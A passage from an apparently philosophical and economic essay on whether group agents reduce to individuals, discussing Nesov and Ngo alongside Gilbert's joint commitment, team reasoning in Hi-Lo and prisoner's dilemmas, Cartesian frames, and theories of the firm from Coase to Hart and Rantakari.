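Which reply is better depends on why she consults the judges. If she treats their opinions as evidence about the caterer, choosing the rule is a task for her individual rationality. But if she wants to do what they would endorse, perhaps because they are the trustees of a fund and the money isn't hers, the rule should be theirs too. She could ask which rule they would vote for, but the first two judges think the caterer isn't liable, so once they had seen the table they would have a reason to vote for counting votes on liability. Before seeing it, they might have voted the other way. So somebody has to decide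 whether the judges choose the rule before or after seeing the table, and if they never meet, only Clara can decide this.

A real committee usually has rules that its members adopted before they knew what cases would come up, so Nesov's phrase "the way their coalition would endorse" has a definite meaning for it. For a coalition that exists only in the listener's mind, the phrase partly means what the listener would endorse. This doesn't undermine Nesov's view of what "agent" should mean, since Clara can follow any rule she likes. But an explanation of her rulings has to include how the judges' votes combine, as well as what each judge thinks.

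The problem gets worse when the questions arrive one at a time. List and Pettit imagine a political party whose members vote in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. In September they have to decide whether to spend less on everything else. If the majority says no, the party has promised something it can't deliver without borrowing. A listener who had resolved to carry out every majority decision would be in the same position by September, and would need a further rule for when an old decision overrides a new majority.

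### A private resolution and a shared one

Even if the advisers have a definite answer, Ruth still has to stick to it, and the philosopher Margaret Gilbert thinks a private resolution binds a person only weakly. Her *Joint Commitment* (2015) describes Sophia, who decides to have lunch at Cafe Rosso and then absent-mindedly walks the other way. Sophia has made a mistake, even if she picked the cafe on a whim, so her decision has some force. But she can cancel it whenever she likes by changing her mind, and then walking the other way is not a mistake.

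A *joint commitment* is harder to cancel. Two people normally create one when each openly shows that they are ready for it and both know this has happened, as when one says "Shall we dance?" and the other says "Yes, let's." After that, neither can cancel it alone unless they have a special understanding. Each can demand that the other carry on, and can rebuke them for stopping.

Gilbert (2022), in *A Simple Theory of Acting Together*, gives the example of Marta and José, who are walking to the bank together. If José announces halfway that he is going home, Marta can object in a way that a passer-by can't, because he should have asked her first. Two acquaintances who fall into step on Fifth Avenue are different, because both understand that they are walking together only as long as it suits them.

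Ruth's advisers are in the passer-by's position. If she builds a car park, they may think her foolish, but she hasn't let them down, because they never knew about her resolution. She could change this by telling them and getting their agreement. Gilbert allows people who are jointly committed to leave a choice to one of them, as when Jane tells her husband "You decide where we go" and he says "Okay!" This comes close to listening in Nesov's sense, but the husband has to answer. Nesov's listener is free to consult people who don't exist, such as Ruth's dead uncle or a hypothetical ten-year-old, but they can't answer, so they can't hold her to anything.

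However, a joint commitment in Gilbert's sense determines what people owe each other, which may differ from what they will do. She accepts that Marta and José could share the goal of reaching the bank while Marta secretly plans to pick a quarrel on the way and José to complain about his knee. Predicting where the two will be in ten minutes requires knowing about these private plans. The commitment gives each of them a reason to go on and someone to answer to if they stop. That is more than Ruth has, but it doesn't guarantee that they will go on, just as the loser of a coin toss for a cake may take the cake despite having someone to answer to.

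The philosopher Michael Bratman thinks that acting together needs no special kind of commitment. Bratman, in *A Planning Theory of Acting Together*, considers two people who share an intention to travel to Boston. He argues that it is enough if five things are true:

1. Each intends that they travel together.
2. Each intends this to happen partly because the other intends it too. (This rules out throwing the other person into the boot of the car.)
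3. Each intends that their detailed plans fit together, and that they respond to each other on the way.
4. Each will normally keep the intention if the other does, and only if the other does.
5. All this is more or less out in the open.

The travellers may depend on each other in the fourth way because they have exchanged promises. They may also do so because neither would enjoy the trip alone, or because each needs the other's help boarding the plane. In those two cases, they can share the intention without owing each other anything. Bratman offers these conditions as sufficient and leaves open whether people could act together in other ways. According to *Intuitions about Joint Commitment*, the disagreement over whether joint action essentially involves joint commitment seems to rest on conflicting intuitions.

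Bratman's account helps Nesov in one way, because it builds a joint activity entirely out of individuals and their plans. But it requires at least two individuals who adjust to each other. Ruth's advisers don't adjust to her, and if the accountant lost all interest in libraries, she would still ask herself what he thought. So Bratman explains how several planners can become something like a coalition, but his account doesn't cover one planner doing this by herself.

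Bratman also holds that a lone planner is under rational pressure not to reconsider her plan unless she learns something new. This is nearly what Ruth needs, but the advisers' answer is something new, and she is supposed to keep her resolution after hearing it. Usually she can say that she knew the answer might disappoint her, so her reasons for trusting them are unchanged. But if they recommended spending everything on a bronze statue of the accountant, she would have a new reason to doubt them. Bratman's norm would then allow her to reconsider, while under Nesov's definition she must still commission the statue.

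### What should *we* do?

A person may also become part of a group agent by changing how she reasons. Natalie Gold, a philosopher, and Robert Sugden, an economist, came to this idea partly through a problem with Bratman's account. In *Collective Intentions and Team Agency* (2006), they imagine two people in conflict over something valuable. If both offer to share, they get 2 each. If one demands everything and the other backs down, the first gets 3 and the second gets 0. If both demand everything, they fight and get −5 each. Suppose everyone knows that the first person always demands and the second always backs down. Each then forms an intention that depends on the other's, much as Bratman's basic condition requires, but they aren't cooperating.

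Bratman excludes such cases with further conditions, for example that each would help the other in at least some circumstances if a problem came up. Gold and Sugden think these conditions rely on an understanding of cooperation that the theory was meant to supply. They argue that an intention is collective because of the reasoning that produced it.

They call this *team reasoning*. Sugden and another economist, Michael Bacharach, had developed the idea separately, and its simplest illustration is a game called Hi-Lo. Two players each choose High or Low without consulting each other:

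| | The other chooses High | The other chooses Low |
|---|---|---|
| **You choose High** | 2 each | nothing |
| **You choose Low** | nothing | 1 each |

Choosing High is surprisingly hard to justify, even though it seems obviously right. Gold, in *Team Reasoning*, cites experiments in which 54 of 56 people chose it. If *p* is the chance that the other player chooses High, then High is worth 2*p* to you and Low is worth 1 − *p*, so you should choose High if *p* is more than a third. But *p* depends on what the other player expects you to do, since she is rational and will choose High if she expects High from you and Low if she expects Low. Standard game theory can't settle what *p* is, because it only gives the best reply to what the other player will do.

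A team reasoner asks what *we* should do, finds the best pair of choices and does her part in it. Gold and Sugden (2007), in *Theories of Team Agency*, set out the conditions under which each player should do her part: both players think of themselves as a single unit, both want the same thing for that unit, one pair of choices is better than all the others, and all of this is common knowledge between them. In Hi-Lo, doing her part means choosing High.

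Players who care about each other can still fail to cooperate. Gold and Sugden consider a prisoner's dilemma in which both players get 8 if they cooperate and 6 if they defect, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 10 and leaves the other with 0. Suppose both players are unselfish and want only to raise the average of their payoffs. The average is 8 if both cooperate, 6 if both defect and 5 if they do different things. A player who expects the other to defect should still defect, because an average of 6 is better than 5. So two unselfish players can both defect and get 6 each. To avoid this, they need to change how they reason as well as what they want.

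Team reasoning is probably the closest thing in philosophy to what Nesov describes. Neither player consists of smaller agents, but both follow the same simple computation, "which pair of choices is best for us?", so they act like one agent.

But Hi-Lo is also a problem for Nesov's hope of getting back to individual rationality. The players could instead listen to the computation "which option comes last in the alphabet?" and both choose Low. If both listen to the first computation, they get 2 each. If both listen to the second, they get 1 each, and if they listen to different ones, they get nothing. Choosing what to listen to is therefore another game of Hi-Lo. An individual who only looks for the best reply to what others will do can't solve it, just as she couldn't solve the original. Nesov needs a broader idea of individual rationality, and he would probably agree, since he thinks most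 decision theories are missing a step here.

### Can one decide to join?

Nesov's agent chooses to listen, and theorists of team reasoning disagree about whether people can choose to reason as a team. Bacharach thought they can't, because a player's reasoning follows from how she sees the problem, and she doesn't choose how she sees it. He compared the prisoner's dilemma to the drawing that looks like a duck or a rabbit. A player who notices what both could gain by cooperating will tend to see a problem for "us", while one who notices that the other might double-cross her will tend to see a problem for "me".

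Sugden thinks people do choose, but they need some assurance that others will reason the same way. Gold and Sugden compare this to ratifying a treaty that comes into force only when enough countries have ratified it. A country that ratifies the treaty has bound itself, but it doesn't have to do anything until enough others ratify it too.

According to Gold, neither Bacharach nor Sugden believes that someone can choose team reasoning as the best means to her ends. Ends belong to some agent, so before we can ask what serves them, we have to know whether the agent is "me" or "us". The philosopher Susan Hurley disagreed, arguing that an individual can see that a group could bring about results she prefers to anything she could achieve alone, and can join for that reason. Gold objects that once we accept that both individuals and groups can be agents, it isn't clear why the individual's preferences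 should decide whether she acts as an individual or as part of a group.

Nesov needs something like Hurley's view, since his agent starts as an individual and decides whom to listen to. This view seems to work in Hi-Lo, because 2 is the best result both for me and for us. In the prisoner's dilemma above, if the other player reasoned as a member of the team, I would get 10 by defecting instead of 8 by cooperating. So my own ends give me a reason to join the team only if my joining affects what she does, or if I expect her to reason as I do.

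Bacharach also considered players who can't be sure of each other. Suppose each player has a probability ω of seeing the problem as "ours", and defects otherwise. If those who see it as "ours" cooperate, the average payoff is

8ω² + 5 × 2ω(1 − ω) + 6(1 − ω)²,

which is more than 6 when ω is above a half. So team reasoners should cooperate only if they think that at least half of people would see the problem as they do. Bacharach thought this could explain why people are so divided. Gold and Sugden report that typically 40 to 50 per cent cooperate when people play the game once, for money, with an anonymous partner.

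The experimental evidence for team reasoning is thin. People who identify with a group also tend to like its members more and expect more cooperation from them, and either of these could explain why they cooperate without team reasoning. Experiments with coordination games avoid some of these difficulties, but Gold says the four main ones had mixed results.

A team also needs a goal. In Hi-Lo this is easy, but when the members' interests conflict, the team has to trade them off. Many theorists use the average of the members' payoffs, which can mean sacrificing one member for the rest. Sugden prefers to count a plan as good for the team only if everyone does better than they could guarantee for themselves. So team reasoners have to choose a rule, as Clara did, and expect each other to choose the same one.

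### Earlier and later selves

Ruth might also keep her resolution by treating herself as a team. Gold describes a common model of temptation, in which a person is a series of selves, each deciding for one moment. If tonight's self goes out, she enjoys herself, but next week's self fails the exam. Even if tonight's self cares about next week's, she may not care enough to stay in. But if the selves think of themselves as a team over time, tonight's self has a reason to do her part in an earlier self's plan. Gold adds that this works even if she feels no connection to the person who will sit the exam.

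Ngo's version relies on exchange, as when Joan the vet keeps her younger self's promise about the cello so that her older self will keep the promises she makes now. An agent whose selves trust each other can do far more than one whose selves don't. Nobody would start a six-year medical degree if she expected to lose interest before finishing it. So Ngo suggests in *Coalitional agency* that keeping such bargains may be a *Schelling point*, an arrangement that many agents would settle on without discussion because it stands out. He calls the idea speculative, and one of his main research aims is to find out whether such a point exists.

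But loyalty in return for loyalty can fail when Ruth knows in advance when it will end. Suppose she has to spend the library money over exactly ten years, and would prefer to build a car park in each of them. In the tenth year, no later Ruth will control any of the money, so she has no future loyalty to lose and builds a car park. In the ninth year, she can foresee that the next Ruth won't be loyal whatever she does now, so she builds one then too. The same reasoning applies in every year back to the first. This reasoning fails if Ruth never knows which year will be the last. People usually don't know this about their own lives, but they usually do about a library budget.

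It also fails if Ruth is updateless and settles her policy for all ten years at the start. Ngo notes the connection and thinks the main advice of updateless decision theory is, in a sense, to respect one's past selves. But an agent that is already updateless keeps its resolutions anyway, and we wanted to know how Ruth could become that kind of agent.

So on both Gold's and Ngo's accounts, Ruth is a reliable listener because her several selves cooperate. This is only mildly awkward for Nesov, whose listener was supposed to be a single agent, because Gold says that dividing a person into selves is a way of modelling her and doesn't commit anyone to the view that she really has such parts. Bratman's planner, who is a single agent, also resists temptation.

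### Giving up options and joining a team

The mathematics of Cartesian frames separates the two things that Ruth and the committee do. *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, 2020) describes an agent by a triple (*A*, *E*, ·). *A* is the set of the agent's options, *E* is the set of situations its surroundings could be in, and the dot is a rule that gives the resulting world for each pair of an option and a situation. Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021), in a paper also called *Cartesian Frames*, treat an agent's freedom to choose among its available actions as basic. The framework doesn't include beliefs or goals, so "subagent" has a broader meaning here than in Ngo's theory.

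*Cartesian Frames Definitions* defines one agent as a subagent of another if its choice, together with things it doesn't control, determines which option the larger agent takes. *Additive and Multiplicative Subagents*, a post in the series where Garrabrant presented the theory, distinguishes two special cases.

An *additive subagent* is an agent that has committed itself, compared with the same agent beforehand. It has the same surroundings but fewer options. Suppose Ruth's advisers can recommend the reading room or paying the debts, and she can respond to either by building the reading room, paying the debts or building a car park. She then has 3 × 3 = 9 policies, such as "pay the debts if they say so, otherwise build a car park." After resolving to follow the advice, she has one. In symbols, if *Y* is her original set of policies, *X* is the part of it that she keeps and *Z* is her surroundings,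 then

Ruth before = (*Y*, *Z*) and Ruth after = (*X*, *Z*).

A *multiplicative subagent* is a member of a team, compared with the whole team. When the teacher, the accountant and the builder sit on the committee and each vote for the reading room or the debts, they can vote in 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 ways. The committee as a whole chooses among all eight. The teacher controls only her own vote, and the four ways the others can vote are part of her surroundings. If *X* is her set of votes, *Y* is the others' and *Z* is everything outside the committee, then

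the committee = (*X* × *Y*, *Z*) and the teacher = (*X*, *Y* × *Z*).

Ruth gets her composite behaviour by giving up options, while the teacher contributes to the committee's behaviour by controlling a share of its choices. The post then proves that whenever one agent is a subagent of another, the relationship combines these two. In its example, a group of children commit themselves to football over baseball and so become a football team, and Alice is one player on that team. Commitment and membership are therefore compatible accounts of what a subagent is, and the theorem gives neither Nesov nor Ngo a reason to drop the other's account.

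The theory also gives the same result as Nesov for the library. Once Ruth has only one policy left, the advisers' opinions determine how she spends the money, just as their votes do on the committee. But this result depends on deleting her other eight policies from the frame. If Ruth can still change her mind, she has all nine, and the smaller frame doesn't describe her. We have to look at the agent to tell whether the deletion is accurate. It may well be accurate for a program that nobody can edit, but Ruth still owns the money and still likes car parks, so she could change her mind.

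## Whether companies reduce to contracts between individuals

Ruth made her resolution about the library money privately, so nobody can hold her to it. A waitress who takes a job in a café also lets somebody else decide much of what she does, but she signs a contract and earns a wage. Ngo had people like her in mind when he compared Nesov's view to dropping companies from economics. He expected readers to find that absurd, but economists have argued about the idea since the 1930s, and some well-known ones more or less accept it.

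### Why anyone has a boss

Coase (1937), in *The Nature of the Firm*, asked why companies exist if, as economists taught, prices coordinate production with nobody in charge. If welders earn more in one town than in another, they move there until the difference disappears. But a worker who moves from one department of a factory to another usually does so because someone told him to. The economist D. H. Robertson had compared companies within the market to "lumps of butter coagulating in a pail of buttermilk".

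He rejected some easy answers. If people liked taking orders, they would accept lower wages in order to have a boss, but most seem to prefer being their own master. If people liked giving orders, bosses would pay for the privilege, whereas most bosses earn money by it. (Coase added in a footnote that some small shopkeepers were said to earn less than their assistants.)

Coase's own answer was that using the market has costs. Suppose Rosa runs a café without employing anyone. Every morning she has to find out what people charge for making coffee, waiting at tables and washing up, and agree terms with someone for each job. The waitress has to agree with the washer-up how soon the cups will come back. When a party of thirty walks in at noon, they all have to negotiate again. If Rosa employs them instead, each signs one contract to do what she tells them, within limits, in return for a wage.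 The contract only needs to state the limits. Coase noted that a contract without limits would be voluntary slavery, and that no court would enforce it.

Such a contract is particularly useful when people can't see far ahead. Rosa knows she will want help in March, but not whether she will want it at the sink or the till. The employee may not mind which, so their contract leaves it open. The company grows as Rosa takes over more transactions that the market used to handle. According to a VoxEU column on Coase's theory, it stops growing when the trouble of running everything from one office outweighs the saving from not using the market.

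Coase's employee closely resembles one of Nesov's listeners. She chooses an employer for reasons such as the hours and the wage, agrees beforehand to use the employer's instructions in a set way, and then carries them out. Her rule includes limits on which instructions she follows, just as Ruth might follow her advisers only on sums up to £50,000. So Nesov can describe a company with the one relation he already has. But Coase also offers Ngo some support, because he explains that so much of the listening is to one person because that arrangement costs less.

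Coase is less helpful to Ngo's design for a mind. He thought the defining feature of a company was that instructions replace prices, while Ngo wants Joan's subagents to trade in a prediction market and bid for control of her Saturday nights. This makes Joan more like a market than a company by Coase's test. Coase did allow for mixtures, such as a department store that may assign floor space to its sections or let them bid for it, or a Lancashire weaver who could rent power and a place to work and get his loom and yarn on credit. But if companies exist because trading is costly, Ngo has to explain why subagents can trade easily inside a head. He does say that subagents share many facts and experiences, which would at least save them the trouble of finding out the prices.

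### Firing the grocer

In 1972 Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz argued that employers have no special authority and that the firm has "no power of fiat". On their view, telling a waitress to clear a table is much like telling a grocer to put in another pound of tomatoes. If an employee does something her employer dislikes, he can fire her or take her to court, just as he can stop shopping at a grocer's or sue over bad fish.

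They explained companies by *team production*, work in which nobody can easily tell who contributed what. Suppose four men carry pianos and share the takings equally. Each could add 20 to the takings by working harder, but the extra effort is worthwhile to him only if he gets more than 10 for it. His share of the 20 is only 5, so he doesn't bother. The others don't either, and together they forgo a net gain of 40. A foreman could solve this if he had a separate contract with each man, the right to change any of those contracts, and the right to keep whatever money was left after paying the men. Since he keeps what is left, he has a reason to watch the others carefully without anybody watching him. The arrangement consists of ordinary contracts, and its only special feature is that one person is party to all of them.

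In *Theory of the Firm*, Jensen and Meckling (1976) thought that joint work explained only a small part of what goes on in companies. They regarded most organisations, including universities, cities and the US federal government, as "legal fictions", which the law lets us treat as individuals. In their view, each serves as a *nexus*, or meeting point, for contracts. Lenders, suppliers and customers have contracts with a company too. For example, a customer who has bought a toaster usually still has a contract with the shop, since she can return it if it doesn't work. Jensen and Meckling therefore saw little sense in asking who is inside a company.

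Jensen and Meckling wrote that "the firm is not an individual." They argued that its behaviour, like the wheat market's, results from many people with conflicting aims, and nobody asks what the wheat market is trying to achieve. This is almost the view that Ngo thought absurd. Jensen and Meckling admitted that their definition of the firm had little content of its own, but valued it for the questions it raised about why people make the contracts they do. Later economists often cited the definition but rarely used it.

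Jensen and Meckling's account doesn't quite reduce companies to contracts between individuals, because it describes the contracts as running between the company, which they call a legal fiction, and everyone else. The washer-up at Rosa's Café Ltd, for example, has a contract with the company and none with the waitress. Listing the company's contracts can't eliminate the company from the account if it is a party to all of them. Replacing the company with its shareholders is also difficult, because they can usually sell their shares without asking the washer-up, and her contract stays the same.

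Jensen and Meckling's argument that companies don't have goals might also apply to individual people. If Ngo is right about Joan, her behaviour results from many subagents with conflicting aims, and it should be as misleading to ask what she wants as to ask what the wheat market wants. Jensen and Meckling avoid this conclusion by building into their theory the assumption that individual people pursue goals consistently. That may be a good assumption, but their study of companies gives no independent evidence for it. Ngo would probably like the comparison between people and companies, though less so if it implied that neither has any goals.

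### Somebody else's printing press

The best-known reply to the reductionists concerns things that contracts leave out. Suppose Leah can spend 60 on preparing a book that will bring in 100, but only if she prints it on Tom's press. She can't recover the 60 once she has spent it. If she and Tom then bargain and split the 100 evenly, she gets 50 and has lost 10. She expects this, so she never starts the book, and together they miss a gain of 40. Economists call this the *hold-up problem*. If Leah owned the press, she would keep the whole 100 and go ahead.

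She and Tom could agree on a price for the press beforehand, say 20, which would leave her 20 better off. That works if they can describe exactly what Tom has to provide. *Incomplete Contracts and Control* (Hart, 2017) gives the example of a power plant next to a coal mine. The contract between plant and mine fixes the quantity, quality and price of the coal for many years, but ten years later the ash content, which nobody had thought to specify, turns out to matter. High-ash coal is cheaper to dig and more expensive to burn. The mine's owner can charge a high price for switching to cleaner coal, because bringing coal from elsewhere would cost the plant even more. A cautious builder might therefore put the plant halfway between several mines and pay more for transport.

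In 1983, Hart and Sanford Grossman tried to understand why one company would buy another when it could sign a contract with it. They concluded that owning something means having the right to decide how it is used whenever the contract doesn't specify, which they called a *residual control right*. If the plant's owner buys the mine, for example, he can order cleaner coal instead of negotiating for it. Hart later developed the theory with John Moore.

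Ownership also has a drawback. Suppose Tom could make an improvement to the press worth 20 by giving up evenings he values at 15. If he owns the press, he keeps the 20 and is 5 better off. If Leah owns it, he needs her permission, and she can demand half of the 20 in return. He would then get only 10 for his evenings, so he doesn't make the improvement. Leah should still own the press in this case, because the book is worth 40 and the improvement yields a net gain of only 5. If the book were worth less and the improvement more, Tom should keep the press.

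The theory also explains some real changes in ownership. According to VoxEU, when trucking companies began to fit computers that monitored how drivers treated their trucks, ownership of the trucks shifted from the drivers to the companies. Before companies could check how people drove, they could not easily write contracts requiring careful driving, so it made sense for drivers to own the trucks they might otherwise ruin. The boundary of the company expanded to include the trucks, although the drivers and their work were much the same as before.

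In *Transaction Cost Economics* (2009), Williamson says that working at the antitrust division of the US Department of Justice showed him that economists and people who study organisations needed each other's work. His theory puts more weight on disputes that follow unforeseen events, which may be cheaper to settle between people who work for the same company. Hart says that Coase and Williamson define a company by authority over people, while he defines it by control over things. The difference matters if only Tom can work the press. Leah then gains little by buying it, since he can demand an enormous pay rise before he prints anything.

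Control over assets also helps to answer Alchian and Demsetz. An employer who fires his secretary keeps the desk and the files, but when a customer "fires" his grocer by shopping elsewhere, the grocer keeps the shop.

### A contract for every surprise

In 1999 Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole found a serious gap in this reply. Leah and Tom only have to agree how to divide whatever their cooperation turns out to be worth, which they can do without foreseeing what will happen. For example, they can settle in advance how to share the 22 if it turns out to be worth 12 to her and 10 to him. They need a way to make each other report those values honestly, and Maskin and Tirole showed how a contract could provide one.

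Suppose the mine's manager reports that a load of clean coal costs her £10 to dig. The power plant's owner can accept this and pay her accordingly, or challenge it by claiming that the true cost is £6. If he challenges, she pays a large fine to an outsider and may then sell the coal for £8, halfway between the two figures. If it costs her £10, she will refuse, and the plant's owner pays a fine for accusing her falsely. If it costs £6, she will sell for a £2 profit, which proves that she lied, and the outsider gives her fine to the plant's owner. So she does best to tell the truth, and he does best not to challenge it.

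With contracts like this one, it would hardly matter who owned the mine. They also resemble what Nesov recommends, since both sides commit to a procedure before they know what it will produce. But Hart doesn't know of anyone who has used one. He doesn't think judges are the reason, because many of them could learn how such contracts work. He concludes that the parties aren't fully rational, and has moved on to a theory in which they treat a contract as a guide to what is fair and do worse work when they think they got less than they deserve.

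Ngo's comparison is less one-sided than he made it sound. Economists have found it surprisingly hard to show that companies are necessary if people are perfectly rational, and according to VoxEU they still have no convincing general theory of why companies exist. But the evidence about people who actually run cafés and coal mines supports Ngo. Likewise, his objections to Alice and Bob's merger became strong only when the bargaining was less than ideal. He can also point out that Maskin and Tirole replace ownership with an incentive-compatible decision procedure, which is what he thinks coalitions consist of.

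### Obeying without looking

Rantakari (2025), in *Simon says?*, modelled authority without any enforceable contracts. In the model, two people work together repeatedly. They can each judge and carry out their own task, or one of them can judge both tasks and tell the other what to do. The subordinate is free to disobey, but he obeys because the relationship is worth more to him than anything he could gain by damaging it.

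Herbert Simon, who studied how organisations make decisions, described a subordinate as someone who follows a superior's decision "without independently examining the merits of that decision". Rantakari's 2018 draft of *Simon Says?* has one superior and two subordinates, who could also examine an instruction before following it, and choose not to. This is probably as close as economics comes to listening in Nesov's sense.

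Ignorance can be useful because information that would help someone do a job well may also tempt him to do it badly. Suppose a gallery tells its driver where and when to deliver a crate, but not that it contains a painting worth half a million pounds. He delivers it on time and isn't tempted to steal it. But his employer can also exploit his ignorance, for instance by having him deliver paintings the gallery has stolen. Rantakari found that either arrangement can be better.

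In the draft, whether people do better with a superior depends largely on how much they care about their future dealings. If they care a great deal, they can share everything they know and manage without one, because nobody wants to risk the relationship. If they care moderately, they do better with a superior who hides information that would tempt them to cheat, as long as finding things out isn't too much harder for her than for them. If they care very little, she can't hide enough to keep them honest, so they might as well judge their own tasks, although they won't achieve much.

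Nesov's listener, Ruth, has to carry out whatever her advisers decide, even if they ask for a bronze statue of the accountant. Rantakari's subordinate obeys only as long as he benefits, so a sensible superior doesn't give him orders he would be better off refusing. Simon thought that the superior's restraint mattered as much as the subordinate's obedience. She adjusts to him while he follows her, which fits Ngo's expectation that realistic agents form clusters whose members all listen to each other.

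### One policy for a hundred people

A company with 100 employees contains 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 pairs. If they relied on separate contracts, each pair would need an agreement about shouting, borrowing things and covering for each other when sick, and a newcomer would have to negotiate 100 more. An HR policy replaces all these agreements with one document, which is the simplification Ngo had in mind. To change the rule about sick leave, somebody rewrites a paragraph instead of amending 4,950 agreements.

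The number is less impressive than it looks, because if the 4,950 agreements all had the same wording, we could describe them in a sentence too. The policy can replace them because everyone follows the same document. That makes the policy a shared computation, but it has no beliefs or goals of its own. The rule about which side of the road to drive on replaces far more than 4,950 agreements between motorists, but it doesn't turn them into a company. So the count is a reason to study shared rules, which Nesov already wanted to do.

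Ngo's point about office politics is stronger. With separate agreements, any two people who disliked theirs could change it without involving anyone else. A single policy applies to everyone, so it is worth fighting over. Suppose 30 of the employees are parents, and longer parental leave would be worth £1,000 a year to each of them but cost each of the other 70 employees £300. The parents would gain £30,000 in total and the others would lose £21,000, but the parents would lose a vote by 70 to 30. So they look for allies and find 21 smokers who badly want a smoking shelter. The two groups agree to vote for each other's proposals, and both pass with 51 votes.

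Someone who knew only how each pair of employees got on would not have guessed that the parents, several of whom can't stand smoke, would vote for a smoking shelter. But to predict it, we only needed to know what the 100 people wanted and how they could change the policy; we didn't have to treat the company as an agent. An account of individuals can therefore explain office politics, as long as it includes the rules they share. Ngo is right that separate contracts leave out something important, but in this example they leave out a policy and a voting rule.

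### Ten departments with a veto

If everybody in a company has a say in everything, the company can lose what it saved by having one policy. Ngo raises this worry in *Coalitional agency*, drawing on what the economist Robin Hanson calls *organisational rot*, in which the parts of an organisation stop being separate enough to work on their own and the whole gets worse at doing anything.

Suppose a company has ten departments, any of which can block a proposal, and each independently approves 95% of the sensible ones. The chance that a sensible proposal gets through all ten is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. With twenty departments it is about 36%. If the marketing department could decide on its brochure without the other departments' approval, 95% of its sensible proposals for the brochure would go ahead.

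Besides giving subagents separate areas of control, Ngo suggests reorganising them from time to time. But a reorganisation from above is hard to trust. When head office announces that it will combine two departments, the staff of both tend to suspect that it plans to cut jobs. Ngo hopes that many small, local repairs might work better, though he hasn't worked this out. For example, two departments might notice that they both order the stationery and agree that one of them will stop.

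One reader, drawing partly on techniques for examining one's own subagents, doubted that the loss of separation was the real problem. On this view, subagents compete to get round the boundaries between them, as a department barred from hiring staff might hire consultants. Giving them a say might reduce the conflict, because they could negotiate openly. Companies seem to suffer from both problems, and neither Ngo nor the reader offers a way to tell which is worse in a given case. Rot is at least a definite suggestion about why companies don't grow for ever, whereas economists, according to VoxEU, usually just mention "bureaucratic costs" and move on.

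### Two bakeries and two orchestras

In Ngo's view, companies merge easily because they have something close to a stated goal. Suppose one bakery is worth £60 million, another is worth £30 million, and together they would be worth £100 million. If the owners divide the new company's shares two to one, the first bakery's owners will have shares worth about £66.7 million and the second's will have about £33.3 million. Both groups gain, even if they disagree about what bread to make. Two orchestras, one devoted to Haydn and the other to film music, have no such valuation to use in bargaining.

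Ngo calls goals that others can read *legible*, and thinks that an agent can have them without being an expected utility maximiser. His example was someone who wants money but avoids risk. A reader pointed out that such a person can be an expected utility maximiser if her utility is the logarithm of her wealth. If she has £100 and bets £50 on a fair coin, she will end up with £150 or £50. The expected utility of the bet equals the utility of having about £86.60, so she keeps her £100. Ngo accepted the correction, which doesn't affect his point about legibility.

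Jensen and Meckling give a reason to doubt that companies pursue the goal that makes them easy to merge. A manager who owns the whole company pays the full price of a £10,000 carpet. If he owns a tenth of the company, the carpet costs him £1,000 and the other shareholders £9,000, so he will probably choose a nicer one. The bakeries' share prices also don't measure what the bakers want. A simple goal makes a merger easy to negotiate partly because the negotiators can ignore what most of the people involved want.

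Ngo acknowledges this problem and imagines a small council that will decide how the most advanced AI develops. A dictator could easily bring his country into the arrangement in return for a seat, while the citizens of a democracy might be unhappy about giving their current leader so much power. Ngo wants a way for groups to get the advantages of simple, legible goals without the usual drawbacks. When Dai asked why he was hopeful, one reason Ngo gave was that few existing agents would want their goals to become much simpler, so they have a strong reason to cooperate against the pressure to simplify.

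### Measuring the friction

If we judge how far a group acts as one agent by its transaction costs, as one of Ngo's readers proposed, we need a way to add them up. Jensen and Meckling provide a convenient one. They consider one person who acts on another's behalf, such as a manager acting for shareholders, and count three costs:

total cost = monitoring + assurances + remaining loss.

The shareholders pay to monitor the manager, the manager pays to give them assurances, and the remaining loss comes from decisions that still differ from the ones the shareholders would have wanted. Jensen and Meckling noted that such costs arise whenever people cooperate, including when two economists write a paper together.

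Suppose two brothers run a garage that would make £100,000 a year if one person had both brothers' skills and knowledge. They pay an accountant £4,000 to check the till, spend £1,000 on insurance against each other's mistakes, and lose £7,000 because each keeps the easy repairs for himself. They make £88,000, so they fall 12% short of acting as a single agent. The shortfall has to include the £7,000 as well as the spending. Otherwise, two people who never dealt with each other would count as a perfect agent, because they would spend nothing on checking or insuring against each other.

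Nobody can observe the £100,000. VoxEU makes a similar complaint about Coase. If we explain a company by its low transaction costs, and our only evidence that they are low is that the company exists, we have explained very little. The measure also leaves out how the members achieve their unity. If the older brother frightens the younger one into doing exactly as he says, the garage may run smoothly, but mostly in the older brother's interest.

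According to Coase, there would be no companies if transaction costs vanished, because the market would do everything just as well. According to the reader, everyone in such a market would already be acting as one agent. Both could be right, but then low friction alone doesn't distinguish companies from markets. Companies should appear where transaction costs are lower inside them than across their boundaries. Even then, some transactions are harder inside, such as ordering paper through a procurement office when there is a stationer's across the road.

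### Where one agent stops

Ngo claims that picking out an individual is already a kind of clustering. Comparing cooperation inside and outside a boundary makes this claim more definite, since we could draw an individual's boundary where cooperation suddenly becomes harder. Joan rarely has trouble coordinating her two hands, whereas she and her husband can book the same week for two different things.

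Economists have found it hard to say where a company ends. Coase wrote that there was no hard and fast line between a company and a market, because one person may direct another to a greater or lesser degree. Jensen and Meckling saw little point in drawing one. Hart draws the line around the things that one owner controls, and that line moved when trucks were fitted with computers. If people are clusters in the same sense, it should sometimes be unclear where a person ends. But Joan's boundary has stayed roughly the same since she was born, despite new technology, so the individual seems a much less arbitrary unit than the trucking company.

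Hart's line also goes around presses and coal mines, which have no beliefs or goals, so even a useful cluster needn't consist of agents.

The economists also give Nesov good reason to distinguish a useful unit from a definition. Coase defined a company as the relationships that arise when the use of resources depends on an *entrepreneur*, his word for the person giving directions. That definition already includes Rosa as the entrepreneur. If we then defined Rosa as a kind of company, we would need another entrepreneur inside her before the definition told us anything. Alchian and Demsetz, Jensen and Meckling, and Hart also start with people who have their own aims and ask why they would form a company. Companies are still a useful unit, because an economist can't explain who owns the trucks without mentioning them.

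### Staff who can't resign

Ngo's comparison works best for a composite agent whose members are people, or AI systems that could also run separately. These members exist before they join and can usually leave. Coase relied on their ability to leave when he said that people can always go back to the market if an entrepreneur serves them badly. It also affects how members bargain. If Tom could rent his press to someone else for 60, he wouldn't rent it to Leah for 50.

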